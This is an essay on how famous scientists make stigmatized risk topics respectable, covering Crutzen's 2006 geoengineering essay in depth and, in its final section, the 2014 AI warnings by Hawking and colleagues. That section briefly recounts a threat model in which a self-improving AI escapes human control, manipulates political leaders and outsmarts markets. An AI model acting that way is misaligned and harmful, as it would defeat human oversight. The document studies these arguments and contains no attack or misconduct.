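# How Eminent Scientists Make Stigmatized Risk Topics Respectable: Crutzen, Hawking, Hinton and Bengio

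## How a risk topic becomes disreputable, and what a famous scientist can change

Scientists who raise certain dangers at a conference or in a grant application risk looking like cranks or alarmists, and colleagues may hold the choice of subject against even careful work. Seriously discussing a *stigmatized topic* like this damages a scientist's reputation or chances of funding or publication, whatever the quality of the work. A *legitimizer* is a person of great standing who takes up such a topic in public. This happens only occasionally, but when it does, the topic seems to become less risky for everyone else to discuss.

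In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay on cooling the Earth by putting sulfur into the stratosphere. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in public that humans might not be able to control artificial intelligence. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the deep-learning methods behind current AI, said that their own field might endanger humanity. Even if these scientists made their subjects respectable, it is hard to tell whether their fame or their arguments did so.

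### What makes a topic stigmatized

Stigma attaches to the person who studies a topic. It consists of what colleagues would think of them, so no authority can lift it the way a government ban on research can be repealed. Stigma also differs from secrecy, since classified work can carry great prestige among the people cleared to do it, and from unpopularity, since many subjects attract few readers and little money without anyone thinking less of the scientists who study them.

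Solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, shows that a topic can become disreputable without being banned or kept secret. David Keith, a physicist then at the University of Calgary, described its history in a talk to climate scientists. A report on carbon dioxide that reached President Johnson in 1965 offered geoengineering as its only remedy. A 1977 report by the US National Academy of Sciences included a serious section on the idea, and an Academy study in the early 1990s compared ways of getting sulfur into the atmosphere, including naval guns. All of this was in official documents. Then climate change became a prominent political issue, and in Keith's account the subject became "politically incorrect". Research more or less stopped, and so did discussion in "polite society".

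Keith gave the talk in Kona, Hawaii, at a symposium marking half a century of carbon dioxide measurements. The program of the *50th Anniversary of the Global CO2 Record* (2007), from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, lists it for Friday, November 30, 2007. Keith opened by telling his listeners that they might be forgiven for thinking someone had "let the lunatics out of the asylum". He said their skepticism was the right reaction and asked them to hold it a little. He probably made the joke because he expected them to be thinking it already. Whatever Crutzen's essay had changed since it appeared the year before, a physicist who had known the subject for some fifteen years still thought it wise to begin with an apology.

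There were two separate objections in that room. One was that the idea is nutty. The other, which Keith took to be the underlying reason for the silence, was that talking about it does harm, because people who hear of a cheap way to cool the planet will work less hard at cutting emissions. He shared that fear, and for much of those fifteen years he had said that scientists should keep quiet because of it. A Nobel Prize helps allay the suspicion that a speaker is a crank, but it doesn't show that the conversation is harmless, and it may make that worry worse, since more people listen to a laureate.

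The evidence of stigma is weaker for artificial intelligence. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, the author recalls thinking that AI was pure science fiction before starting college in 2007, with no idea that anyone had researched it. This is a student's impression, and it is more about AI in general than its dangers. A scientist's remark in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a collection of researchers' views, is more relevant. He had been raising the issue with academic colleagues, and found that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern" were privately taking it very seriously. Stigma would produce this combination of private worry and public silence, but researchers may also keep quiet because they have doubts or because nobody asked. Both recollections are weaker evidence than Keith's opening joke, and neither shows anyone laughing at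 a machine-learning researcher.

### Attention, permission and evidence

A respected person who takes up a stigmatized topic brings three things to it. *Prestige* is standing that comes from prizes, past discoveries or fame, apart from what the person is now arguing. *Domain expertise* is tested knowledge of the subject. *Content* is the reasons, data and calculations, which would be the same if someone unknown had offered them. The effect depends on which of the three the audience responds to.

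The simplest is an *attention effect*, in which more people read or report a claim because of who made it. On its own, this increases press coverage without changing what laboratories do. Keith described late 2007 in similar terms. There had been a "huge feast of press" about Crutzen's essay and the blogs were full of geoengineering, but there was essentially no research on what the impacts might be. He thought this combination was dangerous because the worst outcome would be for people to cut emissions less, relying on a fix that then didn't work.

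A *permission effect* occurs when a respected person works on or speaks about a topic and others then feel safe to do the same. The new work should come from people who already thought the topic mattered but had kept that to themselves. They change their estimate of how colleagues will react, not their beliefs about the danger. Keith's talk includes one possible case. Philip Rasch, who had experience in modeling sulfur and transport in the stratosphere, took up geoengineering after Crutzen encouraged him to. But personal encouragement from a laureate goes beyond permission, and Keith did not say whether Rasch had wanted to work on geoengineering earlier.

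In an *evidence effect*, people reasonably become more confident in a claim because a competent person believes it. If this effect is present, people who examine the claim should change their beliefs, and the change should be larger when the speaker has domain expertise than when the speaker is only famous.

This is different from being persuaded by the content, as another of Keith's stories shows. In the late 1990s he and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira heard Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, promote geoengineering. Several people at the back, including Keith and Caldeira, stood up and told Wood it would not work. They argued that carbon dioxide and dimmed sunlight act differently across latitudes and seasons, so balancing the global average would still leave a changed climate. Caldeira then went home, ran the climate models, and found that dimming sunlight offset the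 effects of carbon dioxide surprisingly well. It took a calculation to surprise them, because Wood's word had not been enough. If there had been an evidence effect, Caldeira would have raised his estimate that geoengineering could work when he learned that Wood believed it, before running any models.

The effects will overlap. Scientists who feel permitted to work on a topic publish papers, and the content of those papers changes other people's minds, so counting publications some years later is not enough to separate the effects. It helps to know who the new authors were and what they thought beforehand.

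### Why seniority helps

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists who already have credit get more of it. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little. This happened mainly when scientists of unequal rank wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the effect after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. He gave the laureates' testimony some weight because they were describing an injustice that benefited them.

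Merton's further hypothesis, which bears more directly on stigma, is that a finding becomes more visible to other scientists when someone of high rank introduces it. Scientists cannot read everything, so they look for cues such as the author's name. In one study Merton cited, about half of the research reports in psychology's core journals had each been read or skimmed by 1 percent or less of a sample of psychologists soon after publication. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the author's name guided between 15 and 23 percent of readers' choices of article. Stephen and Jonathan Cole scored how visible physicists were to other physicists, and found 85 for Nobel laureates, 72 for other members of the National Academy of Sciences and 17 for those without awards. Merton rightly called the Coles' figures tangential, since they measure how well known a person's whole body of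 work is, not whether anyone reads a given paper.

He thought this was partly justified. Eminent scientists, he argued, choose important problems and hold back weak papers, so it makes sense to read them first. The expectation then partly fulfills itself, because readers who think a paper is probably important read it more carefully and get more out of it. Readers can therefore learn more from the same text when it carries a famous name, even if no more people read it.

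All this explains attention well but hardly explains permission. A better starting point for permission is Hollander (1958), *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, a theoretical paper in social psychology. Edwin Hollander wanted to explain why leaders seem to conform to their group's norms and yet are the ones who change them. He proposed that they conform first and change the norms later. A member who conforms early on and shows competence builds up favorable impressions, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. The amount of credit is how far the member may depart from the group's expectations before the group imposes sanctions. Each departure reduces the credit, and when none is left, the group no longer regards the person as a member. Hollander also supposed that the same departure uses up less credit for a high-status member than for a marginal one.

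In this theory, credit comes from competence at what the group does and from anything else that impresses its members, such as status in the wider world. For scientists, these are roughly domain expertise and prestige, and legitimizers have them in different proportions. In *The Laureate as Public Intellectual*, Fahy (2023) argues that Crutzen's authority to address a wider audience rested on his status among atmospheric chemists, and that this audience was mostly other environmental scientists, scholars and policymakers. Fahy puts Hawking in another category, the celebrity scientist, whom the media turn into an embodiment of science. If Hollander is right, both kinds of standing give a scientist more latitude, though a group with a definite task should give more weight to competence at it.

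In Hollander's theory, a leader with enough credit can break an expectation and can also create a new one for the members at large, which gives them more freedom too. This is the permission effect in the language of group psychology. The leader must still meet the expectations of the leader's own role, and Hollander thought the group probably must also see the leader's wish to belong as strong and sincere. He offered all this as a set of postulates and conceded that some of his assumptions only approximated reality.

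Willingness to deviate does not seem to rise steadily with rank, as it would if it depended only on credit. Phillips and Zuckerman (2001) revived an old conjecture that conformity is highest in the middle of a status order and lower at both ends. On this view, people conform when they value their membership and feel insecure in it. Those at the top feel secure, and those at the bottom have little to gain by conforming. According to a summary from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001), the two sociologists found that the highest- and lowest-ranked stock analysts were the most likely to recommend selling in 1996, when fewer than 5 percent of recommendations were to sell. They also followed 516 Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years and found that those at the top and bottom were the most willing to take up family law, a less prestigious specialty than corporate law.

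Neither market is a science, and *Middle Status Conformity*, Phillips and Zuckerman's working paper, limits their claim to certain kinds of actor, status structure and action. But if the pattern carries over to science, it suggests how a topic stays disreputable. The first people to talk about it will tend to be outsiders and students, who have little to lose and few listeners, and their low standing makes the topic look worse. The mid-career researchers who could do solid work on it keep away. A laureate can speak at less risk. Any permission effect should then be clearest among mid-career researchers, who have reputations to lose and no prize to protect them.

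### The causal question

The claim that a famous scientist's prestige made a topic respectable depends on what would have happened if an unknown author had published the same text, and if the same scientist had published a weaker one.

Write R(s, c) for the response when a speaker of standing s publishes content c. The response might be press coverage, new research or changed beliefs, and the answer may differ for each. Then:

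- the contribution of standing is R(eminent, actual text) − R(unknown, actual text);
- the contribution of content is R(eminent, actual text) − R(eminent, weaker text).

We can observe only R(eminent, actual text), the response to the text the eminent scientist actually published. The contributions of prestige and argument also need not add up to the whole response. Suppose that an excellent essay by an unknown author would have been ignored, and so would a sloppy essay by a laureate. Then prestige and argument each account for the entire response, because removing either would have eliminated it. Merton's account of careful reading makes this sort of interaction quite likely.

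Occasionally an accident shows how the same paper is received with and without a famous name. Merton repeats a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name somehow came off a manuscript he had sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton told this as an anecdote and added that almost nothing was known about how often such things happened.

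For geoengineering, the nearest thing to an unknown author is Keith himself. In 1992 he published an article calling for a coherent, though not large, research program. Fifteen years later he told the audience in Kona that there was still essentially no research. In Keith's view, Crutzen had repeated much of what others had said before, and had said it well, but "it wasn't really what he said that mattered; it was who said it". Keith had made a similar case without a Nobel Prize, which put him in a good position to judge but also gave him a reason to focus on the prize. The comparison is rough because circumstances had changed too. By 2007 emissions were climbing fast and Arctic sea ice was shrinking faster than models had predicted a few years earlier, and Keith cited both as reasons to think again. Crutzen had also won his prize for work on ozone chemistry, and ozone loss is a known side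 effect of putting sulfur in the stratosphere, so his name gave the essay evidence of relevant expertise as well as fame.

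## Paul Crutzen's 2006 essay on reflecting sunlight

Keith believed that Crutzen's name had mattered more than his text. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen 2006) ran nine pages in the journal *Climatic Change*, which labeled it an editorial essay. (Albedo is the share of sunlight that a planet reflects.) Crutzen described a problem in air-pollution policy, did some arithmetic with published numbers, and asked other scientists to do research. He reported no experiments or new model runs.

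### Cleaner air and a warmer planet

Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulfur dioxide, about half of which turns into tiny sulfate particles. These particles cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Crutzen and a colleague had estimated that this cooling cancels between 25 and 65 percent of greenhouse warming. But pollution particles also cause more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, according to a World Health Organization figure that Crutzen cited, and sulfur damages ecosystems through acid rain.

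Governments that clean up sulfur pollution therefore save lives and make global warming worse. Crutzen cited a model study in which a complete cleanup could raise average temperatures by 0.8°C over most continents and by 4°C in the Arctic. Global sulfur dioxide emissions were already falling by 2.7 percent a year.

He wrote that cutting greenhouse gases was "by far the preferred way" out of this dilemma. But stabilizing carbon dioxide would require cutting human emissions by 60 to 80 percent, and they had risen by 2 percent between 2001 and 2002. He called the attempts so far "grossly unsuccessful".

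Crutzen suggested putting a small part of the sulfur in the stratosphere. Sulfate lasts one to two years there, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so a few percent of the sulfur would produce similar cooling, far above the air that people breathe. Balloons or artillery would carry sulfur or hydrogen sulfide to the tropical stratosphere, where burning it would produce sulfur dioxide.

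Crutzen argued that research on reflecting sunlight "should not be tabooed", but he did not call for deployment. He wanted modelling first, then small tests in the atmosphere if the results looked promising. He thought deployment would make sense only if the net advantages were proven and the climate was warming fast, for instance by more than 2°C in total or more than 0.2°C per decade. He warned against using the prospect of deployment to excuse weak climate policy. He thought the best outcome would be emission cuts large enough to make the scheme unnecessary, but that this looked like "a pious wish".

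### The calculation

The numbers come from a volcano. Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 10 teragrams of sulfur into the stratosphere in June 1991 (a teragram, Tg, is a million tonnes), and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of 0.5°C in the following year. Six months after the eruption about 6 Tg of the sulfur was still up there as sulfate. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues had calculated that this amount reduced the heating of the planet by 4.5 watts per square meter. Crutzen divided one by the other:

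- 4.5 W/m² ÷ 6 Tg = 0.75 W/m² of cooling for each Tg of sulfur aloft.

He then needed to know how much cooling to replace. His estimate for all the human-made particles in the lower atmosphere was 1.4 W/m², which gives:

- 1.4 W/m² ÷ 0.75 W/m² per Tg ≈ 1.9 Tg of sulfur aloft.

Sulfate falls out of the stratosphere, so someone would have to keep replacing it. Maintaining 1.9 Tg of sulfur there would take about 1 Tg a year if particles last two years, or about 2 Tg if they last one. Crutzen put the cost at $25 billion per Tg, so the total would be $25 to $50 billion a year, or about $25 to $50 for each person in the rich world. World military spending at the time was close to $1,000 billion a year. The added sulfur would equal 2 to 4 percent of the 55 Tg that people were already releasing near the ground each year.

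Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take more sulfur. Doubling adds about 4 W/m², and each Tg of sulfur in the stratosphere offsets 0.75 W/m², so the total needed is 5.3 Tg. Crutzen did not estimate the cost, but his unit cost and particle lifetimes imply roughly $65 to $130 billion a year. The sky would be somewhat whiter and the sunsets more colorful.

Crutzen presented this rough estimate as a simple approach. He assumed that cooling is proportional to the amount of sulfur and that a steady supply acts much like a single eruption. Steady injection makes smaller particles, but he argued that particles over a wide range of sizes cool about as well and that smaller ones stay up longer. He also called the 1.4 W/m² figure uncertain and mentioned researchers who thought it could be much larger, which would mean more sulfur. The cost is the weakest number because it came from information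 in a 1992 report by the US National Academy of Sciences and a personal communication from a colleague, so a reader could not easily check it.

Ozone loss was the side effect Crutzen knew best. After the Mexican volcano El Chichón erupted in 1982, ozone at 20 kilometers in the middle latitudes dropped by about 16 percent. After Pinatubo, total global ozone fell by about 2.5 percent. The smaller version of the scheme would inject about a fifth as much sulfur as Pinatubo did, so Crutzen expected it to do much less damage. He expected the larger version to do more harm, but still less than Pinatubo. The chlorine that destroys ozone, left over from banned refrigerants, was also declining. But he was again scaling down from volcanoes, and he wanted others to run the models.

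### One new idea, which few readers noticed

Crutzen credited the idea to the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko and the 1992 Academy report, and the only modeling anyone had done to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. In 2000 Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira had dimmed the Sun by 1.8 percent in a climate model and found, to Caldeira's surprise, that this largely canceled the temperature effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Crutzen claimed only that earlier discussions had not linked the scheme to the conflict between clean air and a cool climate. Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist who had been writing about geoengineering since 1991, called this link "an interesting new aspect meriting consideration" in *Geoengineering* (2006), one of the commentaries published alongside the essay.

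The link was also why Crutzen wrote the essay, according to Mark Lawrence, his former doctoral student and longtime colleague. In *Remembering Paul Crutzen*, Lawrence (2021) recalls that Crutzen kept hearing policymakers say they couldn't risk reducing sulfur dioxide because doing so would unmask more warming. It bothered Crutzen that the effort to limit climate change was getting in the way of saving people from air pollution.

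Fahy reports that Crutzen later remarked that people had ignored his air-pollution framing. The ethicist Clive Hamilton's survey of the debate supports this. *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (Hamilton, 2012) cites Crutzen's essay near the start and then gives the three main justifications for research, none of which is air pollution: geoengineering could buy time, it could answer a climate emergency, and it might be the cheapest option.

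Crutzen was partly responsible for this. About half of the essay concerns the failure to cut emissions and the need for an "escape route" from rapid warming, and he stressed the same points to journalists. In *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, an article for *Nature*'s news service, Stafford (2006) quotes him as saying he turned to the idea out of "desperation" at the lack of international action on greenhouse gases. Stafford does not explain that the essay was about a dilemma over clean air.

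### Opposition before publication

Crutzen circulated a draft, and Lawrence remembers a "tremendous backlash". Colleagues feared that discussing the idea would weaken efforts to cut emissions, the same fear that had long kept Keith quiet. Crutzen shared it and revised the paper many times with Lawrence and others, but decided to go ahead.

Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist who was then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in his own commentary that people had opposed publishing Crutzen's essay even after peer review and revision, for "various and sincere reasons that are not wholly scientific". Fahy, who quotes the remark, takes it as a sign that Crutzen's authorship caused the controversy. The remark doesn't show that, because the objectors may have disliked any paper on the subject in a respected journal, though it's easy to see why a laureate's paper would alarm them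 most. Either way, colleagues tried to stop a Nobel Prize winner from publishing peer-reviewed work close to his own field, partly for reasons other than its quality, which is much better evidence of stigma than Keith's joke about lunatics.

Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who edited *Climatic Change*, published the essay with replies, six by Lawrence's count. In *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, a post on the scientists' blog *RealClimate*, the NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt (2006) called the arrangement unusual and explained that geoengineering did "not have a good pedigree". People who opposed emission cuts for other reasons tended to seize on such ideas. The replies made it hard to mistake the essay for the view of the profession.

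Cicerone encouraged research in his commentary, with oversight of any later use. In "The geoengineering dilemma: to speak or not to speak", Lawrence pointed to a strange division among atmospheric scientists, who would happily describe apocalyptic futures under climate change but would not condone studying the futures that geoengineering might bring. MacCracken concluded that research would be prudent. He thought the case for it would be stronger if governments were also doing everything else they could, which he believed they were far from doing.

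The press covered the papers before the journal published them in August. On June 27 the *New York Times* ran an article by William Broad. Its opening survives in Resilience's *Environment* (2006), a digest of the week's news. Broad wrote that few journals had been willing to publish such proposals and few government agencies had been willing to pay for studies, but that now, "in a major reversal", some of the world's most prominent scientists thought the proposals deserved a serious look. The scientist he quotes in the surviving passage is Cicerone. Two weeks later Stafford's article carried the line "Nobel chemist lends weight to geoengineering schemes". Crutzen told Stafford, "I will have friends. I will have enemies."

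### The author's name or the moment

Schneider's explanation was that "the messenger was the message". The science writer Oliver Morton quotes the remark in his book on geoengineering, and the oceanographer Margaret Leinen recalls it in UC San Diego's *Geoengineering Plans Must Account for Ecosystem Impacts*. Morton himself thinks the most important thing about the essay was that Crutzen, "saviour of the ozone layer", had written it. Fahy makes the strongest claim, that the essay's impact rested almost entirely on Crutzen's authority.

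Ina Möller, a political scientist at Wageningen University, disagrees. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of reflections published in 2026 for the essay's twentieth anniversary, she argues that the revival was already under way. The US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department had organized workshops and reports in 2003 and 2004. In 2006 NASA's Ames center and the Carnegie Institution sponsored a conference on managing solar radiation. Möller thinks this activity inside powerful research and defense organizations probably mattered at least as much as Crutzen's "brief intervention". She writes that Crutzen was the ideal figurehead to justify and explain the growth in research that followed.

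The timing of Schmidt's blog post is the best evidence for the first reading. He wrote it on June 28, 2006, and said in it that he had not yet seen the paper, so the paper's argument can't have led him to his prediction. He predicted that scientists would take the idea more seriously because Crutzen had a much more solid reputation among them than Edward Teller, the physicist whom the public most associated with it. When he spoke to Stafford in July, he said again that Crutzen's involvement gave the idea legitimacy, but he doubted that anyone could ever work out the details. He now expected other people to take the subject more seriously, but apparently didn't think the scheme was any more likely to work.

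An earlier issue of the same journal offers a rough comparison. Schneider had published a special issue of *Climatic Change* on geoengineering in 1996, and Crutzen cited articles from it. It had the same editor, the same kind of readers and much of the same content as the 2006 issue, yet the field remained nearly empty afterward. Ben Kravitz, a climate modeler who began working on the subject in 2007, says in *Different Takes* that he read every paper ever published on it in a couple of days. But emissions rose during the ten years between the two issues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Crutzen's name.

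People dropped the essay's air-pollution argument, which also suggests that Crutzen's name drew the response, though this evidence is weaker than it seems. If new content had caused the response, people should have taken up that argument, because it was the new part. But they may still have been responding to old content that had become more persuasive. The claim that emission cuts were failing was stronger in 2006 than in 1996, regardless of who made it.

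MacCracken's commentary helps test Möller's account because he was there for some of the earlier activity. He reports that President Bush's Climate Change Technology Initiative at first included geoengineering, and that officials held a meeting and prepared a draft report in the fall of 2001. This was two years before the workshops Möller lists, so she is right that official interest came before Crutzen. But the meeting did not open up the subject. A powerful argument against proceeding emerged: if there were a cheap way to cool the planet, economic analysis would seem to favor giving up on emission cuts. Supporters fell back on defending research only as a backstop against unexpectedly bad warming. MacCracken could cite the draft only as a personal communication when he replied to Crutzen in 2006.

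Official interest could therefore exist for years without making it easier for a university scientist to publish. It is harder to tell whether the NASA meetings reflect interest that predated Crutzen's essay or interest that the essay created. Möller treats the 2006 conference as a sign that interest was already growing. Fahy lists NASA among the organizations that held meetings after the essay, and cites reporting at the time that some scientists at these meetings decided to enter the field because of it. Möller and Fahy may be using the same event to support opposite conclusions. The scientists' own statements are the closest there is to direct evidence of a permission effect, and they support the view that Crutzen's essay had one.

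Möller's reading fits one thing Crutzen told Stafford, that he had been doubtful about climate engineering until two years earlier, which would be about 2004, when the workshops were taking place. Crutzen gave the failure of climate policy as his reason and did not mention any workshop. Still, he changed his mind when many other people were reconsidering, so his change may be partly a result of the shift that others later credited to him.

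Other eminent scientists were also involved. Cicerone led the most prestigious scientific academy in the United States, and Tom Wigley, a well-known climate scientist, published a paper on the same technique in *Science* that September (UCAR, *Getting serious about geoengineering*). Crutzen claimed less credit for himself than his admirers gave him. *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* (Lawrence and Crutzen, 2016) credits the journal's whole special section, and says only that the section "contributed to" breaking the taboo.

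Bala, whose modeling Crutzen had praised, believes that a single sentence in the essay, which said that research should not be tabooed, changed the field. He benefited from the essay and might be expected to rate it highly, but his choice of sentence is still informative because the sentence contains no data. A graduate student could have written the same words without making anyone feel safer. In the notation of the previous section, the response to the sentence comes almost entirely from the interaction of s and c, since it required someone who could plausibly lift a taboo to actually say this.

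On this evidence, Crutzen's reputation explains the press coverage and the new willingness to publish better than the workshops do. The workshops help explain why institutions were ready to respond. Neither explains why he succeeded in 2006 in particular. The state of climate policy was probably important to the timing.

### The replies to his argument

Despite Crutzen's fame, critics challenged his argument at once. Their most serious objection concerned how long the injections would have to continue. Crutzen thought it an advantage that people could stop them at short notice and the atmosphere would return to its prior state within a few years. The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, blogging as raypierre (2007) in *Gee-Whiz Geoengineering*, saw the particles' short life as the worst danger. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries to millennia and stratospheric sulfate for a few years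 at best, so future generations would have to keep injecting sulfate more or less forever. MacCracken estimated that each year's emissions would commit people to roughly 200 years of injections.

Both sides agree on the chemistry but differ about what "prior state" means. If emissions have continued in the meantime, the atmosphere will contain far more carbon dioxide than before when the sulfate is gone, and the suppressed warming will return. Crutzen's remark therefore holds only for a short trial, after which stopping is safe. Stopping after decades of use could be worse than never having started.

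A second objection is that balancing the global average does not restore the climate. Keith and Caldeira had once raised this with Lowell Wood, and Crutzen relied on Bala and Caldeira's model run to answer it. MacCracken replied that the slow changes in the Earth's orbit that pace the ice ages barely alter the total sunlight the planet receives in a year. They only redistribute it between seasons and latitudes, yet they seem to have driven ice sheets across continents. Two large changes that cancel out on average might therefore also have large effects on the climate. Pierrehumbert added that less sunlight means less evaporation and therefore less rain, even where temperature is back to normal.

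Alan Robock, a climate scientist who had spent decades studying volcanoes, collected objections to imitating an eruption. Begley (2007) reported in *Newsweek* that he could list 20, including damage to an ozone layer that was just starting to recover. He also listed weaker monsoons, continuing ocean acidification, military use, and the question of who would control the temperature. Some of the objections are minor on their own. For example, sulfate scatters far more light than it reflects, which is bad for solar plants that depend on direct sunlight. According to MacCracken, an experimental solar tower at Barstow, California, received only 2 percent less total sunlight after El Chichón erupted, but about 25 percent less direct sunlight, and its power output fell accordingly.

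The list shows how much a calculation of watts and dollars leaves out, though it can't show that geoengineering would be worse than severe warming. Crutzen had conceded that there would be side effects and asked for research to measure them. Several of the items are political, and climate models won't resolve them. MacCracken pointed to a 1970s treaty against hostile modification of the environment, under which one country's cooling program could count as an attack on another. Pierrehumbert doubted that nations unable to agree on emissions would find it easier to agree on a temperature.

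In *Some Doubts about the Ethics of Intentionally Manipulating the Climate System* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner credits Crutzen with reigniting a debate that a wide consensus had kept closed for most of thirty years. He attacks a moral argument for geoengineering research: emission cuts are failing, people may one day have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering, and geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so scientists should do the research now to have it ready. Crutzen comes close to this argument when he writes that, if emissions do not fall and temperatures rise fast, climate engineering is "the only option available" to cool the planet quickly.

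Gardiner objects that the people making this argument treat as bad luck a situation they are still bringing about. The choice between two evils arises only if today's rich countries keep failing to cut emissions, though they could cut them. Choosing the lesser evil would not clear them of blame for creating the situation. And if they expect to fail, it isn't obvious that they owe those who will suffer a research program rather than, say, money and places to live. Gardiner begins with Benjamin Franklin's remark that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can find a reason for whatever one wants to do.

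This objection is strong when a government makes the argument, but weaker against Crutzen, who could not cut the world's emissions himself and had spent years urging others to. For an individual scientist, the failure of climate policy really is a fact to plan around. But other people will take up the argument, and ministers who repeat it will be excusing their own failure to cut emissions.

Nearly all of these critics accepted that scientists could discuss the subject. Pierrehumbert doubted that even 1 percent of the world's climate research money would settle the question in time, and he ended his post by asking to get back to the serious business of cutting emissions. But in the same post he said he was looking forward to a small workshop on the idea at Harvard, and compared it to having "a shiny new toy".

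### Twenty years on

In their joint retrospective, Lawrence and Crutzen concluded that "the overall verdict is still out" on whether breaking the taboo had been worth it. They hoped historians would judge that it had been right to begin careful study when they did. The Research Institute for Sustainability, where Lawrence works, has pointed out that Crutzen foresaw that the idea could be misused as a substitute for climate policy.

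The conditions Crutzen complained about have worsened. Carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 percent above their 2006 level, according to SRM360. Lawrence writes there that research still supports the idea that reflecting sunlight could cool the planet by a degree or more, probably for much less money than achieving the same cooling by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Large uncertainties remain about regional cooling, rainfall and ozone. He also notes that researchers have studied governance, ethics and public opinion alongside the physical science since the first big funding programs, which is unusual for a new technology.

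The subject now has the usual features of a research field. Researchers publish many more papers on it, and Kravitz coordinates a project in which climate-modeling groups around the world run the same geoengineering scenarios and compare results. Britain's Royal Society published an assessment in 2009 and returned to the subject in 2025. The US National Academies issued a report in 2021 and dedicated it to Crutzen, among others. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to a program on cooling the climate that includes small outdoor experiments.

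Outdoor experiments have been much harder to carry out. Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. Private companies have moved faster. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After it launched some from Mexico, the Mexican government announced in 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter sunlight or the weather in 2024, and Florida made it a felony the following year. Supporters of these laws often confused geoengineering with "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the public.

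## Stephen Hawking and the AI warnings of 2014

Crutzen wrote about the stratosphere, which he had studied for much of his career. Stephen Hawking, a Cambridge physicist famous for his work on black holes and the origin of the universe, had no research record in artificial intelligence, but he was far better known than Crutzen. If prestige alone can make a topic respectable, Hawking's warnings in 2014 should have made AI risk respectable.

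British newspapers had already made fun of the subject. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and two others set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with AI as one of its four main concerns, and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Nerlich (2023) recounts this in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, as part of a short history of British press coverage of the idea that AI might destroy humanity.

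### An article by four scientists

On May 1, 2014, the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell had co-written a leading AI textbook, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004. They used *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine, as their starting point. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that it was tempting to dismiss such machines as science fiction, but that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

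Hawking and his co-authors argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. A machine cleverer than its designers could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they credited to the mathematician Irving Good. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They compared its arrival to aliens announcing that they would reach Earth in a few decades. Humanity would presumably prepare for the aliens, yet hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI.

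The article argues its case in much less detail than Crutzen's essay. It gave no probability, date or calculation, and didn't explain why a machine that escaped human control would go on to do harm. Hawking and his co-authors also thought that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and they never suggested that anyone stop building it. One of the four institutes they named was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found. The note about him at the end of the article listed his MIT post and a book he had written, but not his role in the institute.

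Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, and Wilczek the only Nobel laureate. The Independent nevertheless began its headline with Hawking's name and illustrated the article with a picture of him. It credited "a group of leading scientists" in a line under the headline and identified them in notes at the end.

Other outlets went further. UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a wire story from May 3, named the co-authors but attributed the key words to Hawking and changed them. It dropped "potentially" and described the mistake as dismissing the threat of AI, whereas the original piece had described it as dismissing the notion of intelligent machines. Renstrom wrote in *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence* that Hawking was warning "against developing artificial intelligence", which he and his colleagues had not done. Even on Robohub, a robotics site whose readers might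 have known Russell's name, Payne (2014) listed the piece on May 11 as *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*. Journalists focused on Hawking, the celebrity, even though Russell was an expert on AI.

### From Bostrom's book to the January letter

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which explained at length, as the newspaper article had not, why a machine much more intelligent than people might be disastrous for them. In early August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At MIT in October, he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon.

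Hawking made his most famous remark on AI almost in passing, on December 2. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about his new speech system, which involved a basic form of AI. He said that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete.

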